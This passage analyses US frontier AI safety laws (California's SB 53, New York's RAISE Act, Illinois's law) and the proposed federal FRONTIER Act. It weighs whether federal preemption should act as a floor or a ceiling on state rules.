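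CSIS supports the second inference, calling the state laws a "strategic asset" and a possible blueprint for a federal law that could preempt them. It compares nine sets of rules: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine involve assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and publishing a written safety framework. The states also tested what could pass, as strict proposals such as SB 1047 failed while laws closer to companies' existing practices succeeded. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it.

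This is good evidence that a federal version of SB 53 could win support, but not that it would protect the public well. A law that mostly requires what companies already do is easy to adopt partly because it changes little. CSIS itself describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum that stakeholders could agree on, and it cites a study by SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies, in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

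Both inferences are also incomplete. An agreed text gives Congress a reason to enact it, but not to forbid states from adding to it. The differences between state laws are small, which is a reason to leave those laws alone, but a federal law could still bring in federal experts and send reports to a national agency. Congress could accept both points by passing a national law that left the state laws in place.

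### Is SB 53 strong enough for the whole country?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It identified four gaps:

- Nobody independent has to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
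- The law sets no minimum standard. A company could say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new framework.
- A federal version would be hard to update. California passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree.
- Officials have no emergency powers, and a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it.

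The last point is slightly overstated, because SB 53 would require a company to act if it had committed to do so in its own framework. The point about updating matters most, because it explains how the same text could work reasonably well as a California law and badly as a federal one.

ARI thought the RAISE Act was better than SB 53 because the June 2025 bill required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. A month after ARI made that comparison, Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop both rules. Alignment gave Congress a widely accepted text but removed a stricter alternative. If New York had kept its own approach, Congress could eventually have compared the results of two different laws.

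### Why the floor or ceiling matters so much

Suppose Congress enacted SB 53's duties for frontier developers as national law. What happened to the states' own rules would depend on whether Congress set a floor or a ceiling:

| | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour reporting deadline | Remains | Gives way to 15 days |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Go ahead in 2028 | Never begin |
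| Mandatory safety standards in California | Remain possible | Require permission from Congress |
| A state with no frontier AI law | Can add stricter rules | Cannot |

The gaps ARI describes would matter more if federal law set a ceiling rather than a floor, because states could not fill them and they would remain nationwide until Congress acted again. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic member of Congress, made this objection to the Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026. Roll Call quoted him as saying the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling".

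A floor would give companies much less than they want, because they would still have to watch for new state rules and follow the strictest. If Congress adopted the shared text as a floor, the states would give up little. A ceiling would ask little of companies, but it would bar states from setting stricter rules.

The states' rules are so close that a developer would notice little difference for now. The disagreement is mainly about who can change the rules later. Alignment can't settle that disagreement, because states that agree today may still want the power to respond to later developments.

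Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said in the same article that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A strong federal ceiling could pass this test, but one copied from SB 53 would fail it in New York and Illinois.

### How federal proposals treat the aligned laws

| Federal action | Treats the aligned laws as | Why | Source |
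|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | A problem | It creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and considers limiting funds for states with "onerous" ones | CSIS |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | A problem | They ask Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state laws, both existing and future | CSIS |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | A model | It would make similar rules national and displace the state versions | Roll Call |

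The two White House documents criticize state laws for how much they require, so a law could match California's exactly and still count as onerous. But the documents are weak evidence of how officials responded to alignment, because President Trump signed the order eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and the recommendations came out the same month she signed the rewrite.

The June draft is better evidence, because its drafters could see all the aligned text. They adopted the states' $500 million revenue test and their figures for catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "elevate" leading state laws to nationwide standards. In passages that Roll Call quotes, the same document describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as being "federalized", because such standards "belong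 and can be better implemented at the federal level". This argument concerns who should regulate and doesn't depend on any difference between the states' laws.

The draft's frontier rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) cites the patchwork of state laws as a reason for the bill, and one of the sponsors, Scott Peters, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". The sponsors still used this argument after New York and California had aligned their laws, even though most of the bill's definitions came from those laws.

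The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is modeled on the state laws it would displace. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, their three kinds of catastrophic risk with small changes, and most of the ten framework topics. The bill bans "new substantive obligations" from states on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as the ban's targets.

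### Would the FRONTIER Act protect as much as it preempts?

For the largest developers, the bill would require considerably more than SB 53. It covers most of ARI's list:

- **Verification:** large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by an organization with a federal license.
- **Standards:** a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks.
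- **Updating:** the Under Secretary would review those requirements every year and could raise the thresholds for coverage.
- **Emergencies:** the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one.

The bill also closes a loophole that New York copied from California by counting stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face, which California said was not reportable, would probably have qualified. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the rules, with fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation.

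The template argument is right that the states have saved Congress work on definitions, but Congress would still have to build a regulator and a licensing system, which would take much more work than copying SB 53.

The protection would be weaker for companies and models outside the federal definitions, because the preemption clause applies to AI developers in general. If a smaller model proved dangerous, for example, California might want to lower its threshold to 10^25 operations. The bill's transparency rules would not cover that model, and California could not impose its own. The Under Secretary could raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so the public would have to wait for Congress to act, as ARI feared.

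The bill would also exempt some developers that the states now treat as large. It drops the $500 million revenue test and counts a developer as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years has to publish a framework under SB 53. The bill would not require one and would prevent the states from requiring one. However, a startup with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same three years would have to publish a framework under the bill but not under the state laws.

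The bill could also leave most of a year in which no government could enforce a framework requirement. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start and might apply to existing state laws at once. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they took effect before the bill passed. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming a date on which the state duties end. Unlike the June draft, the clause does not expire after three years.

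The clause might leave stricter state rules in place. The three areas it covers do not clearly include rules about which models a company may release, so a deployment ban like New York's original one might survive even if the disclosure duties that replaced it were preempted. Developers could reasonably argue that the federal emergency powers implicitly preempt such a ban. Even so, by aligning their laws, the states concentrated their efforts on the duties that Congress now proposes to take over.

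### Where the federal effort stands in December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from Addicting Info. In early September, LegiScan listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported later that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

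The December 2025 order did not stop states from legislating. By June, according to the Associated Press, they were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal move toward preemption since the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the group contends neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about the order, since a president can't repeal a state statute. But its claim goes too far if it means that agencies can never preempt state law, because Congress can authorize them to issue regulations that do.

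The argument continued in December, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views at a discussion covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Addicting Info describes Colorado's AI law as the test case in court. A ruling on that law could clarify how far states can regulate AI companies, but it might have little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which impose very different duties.
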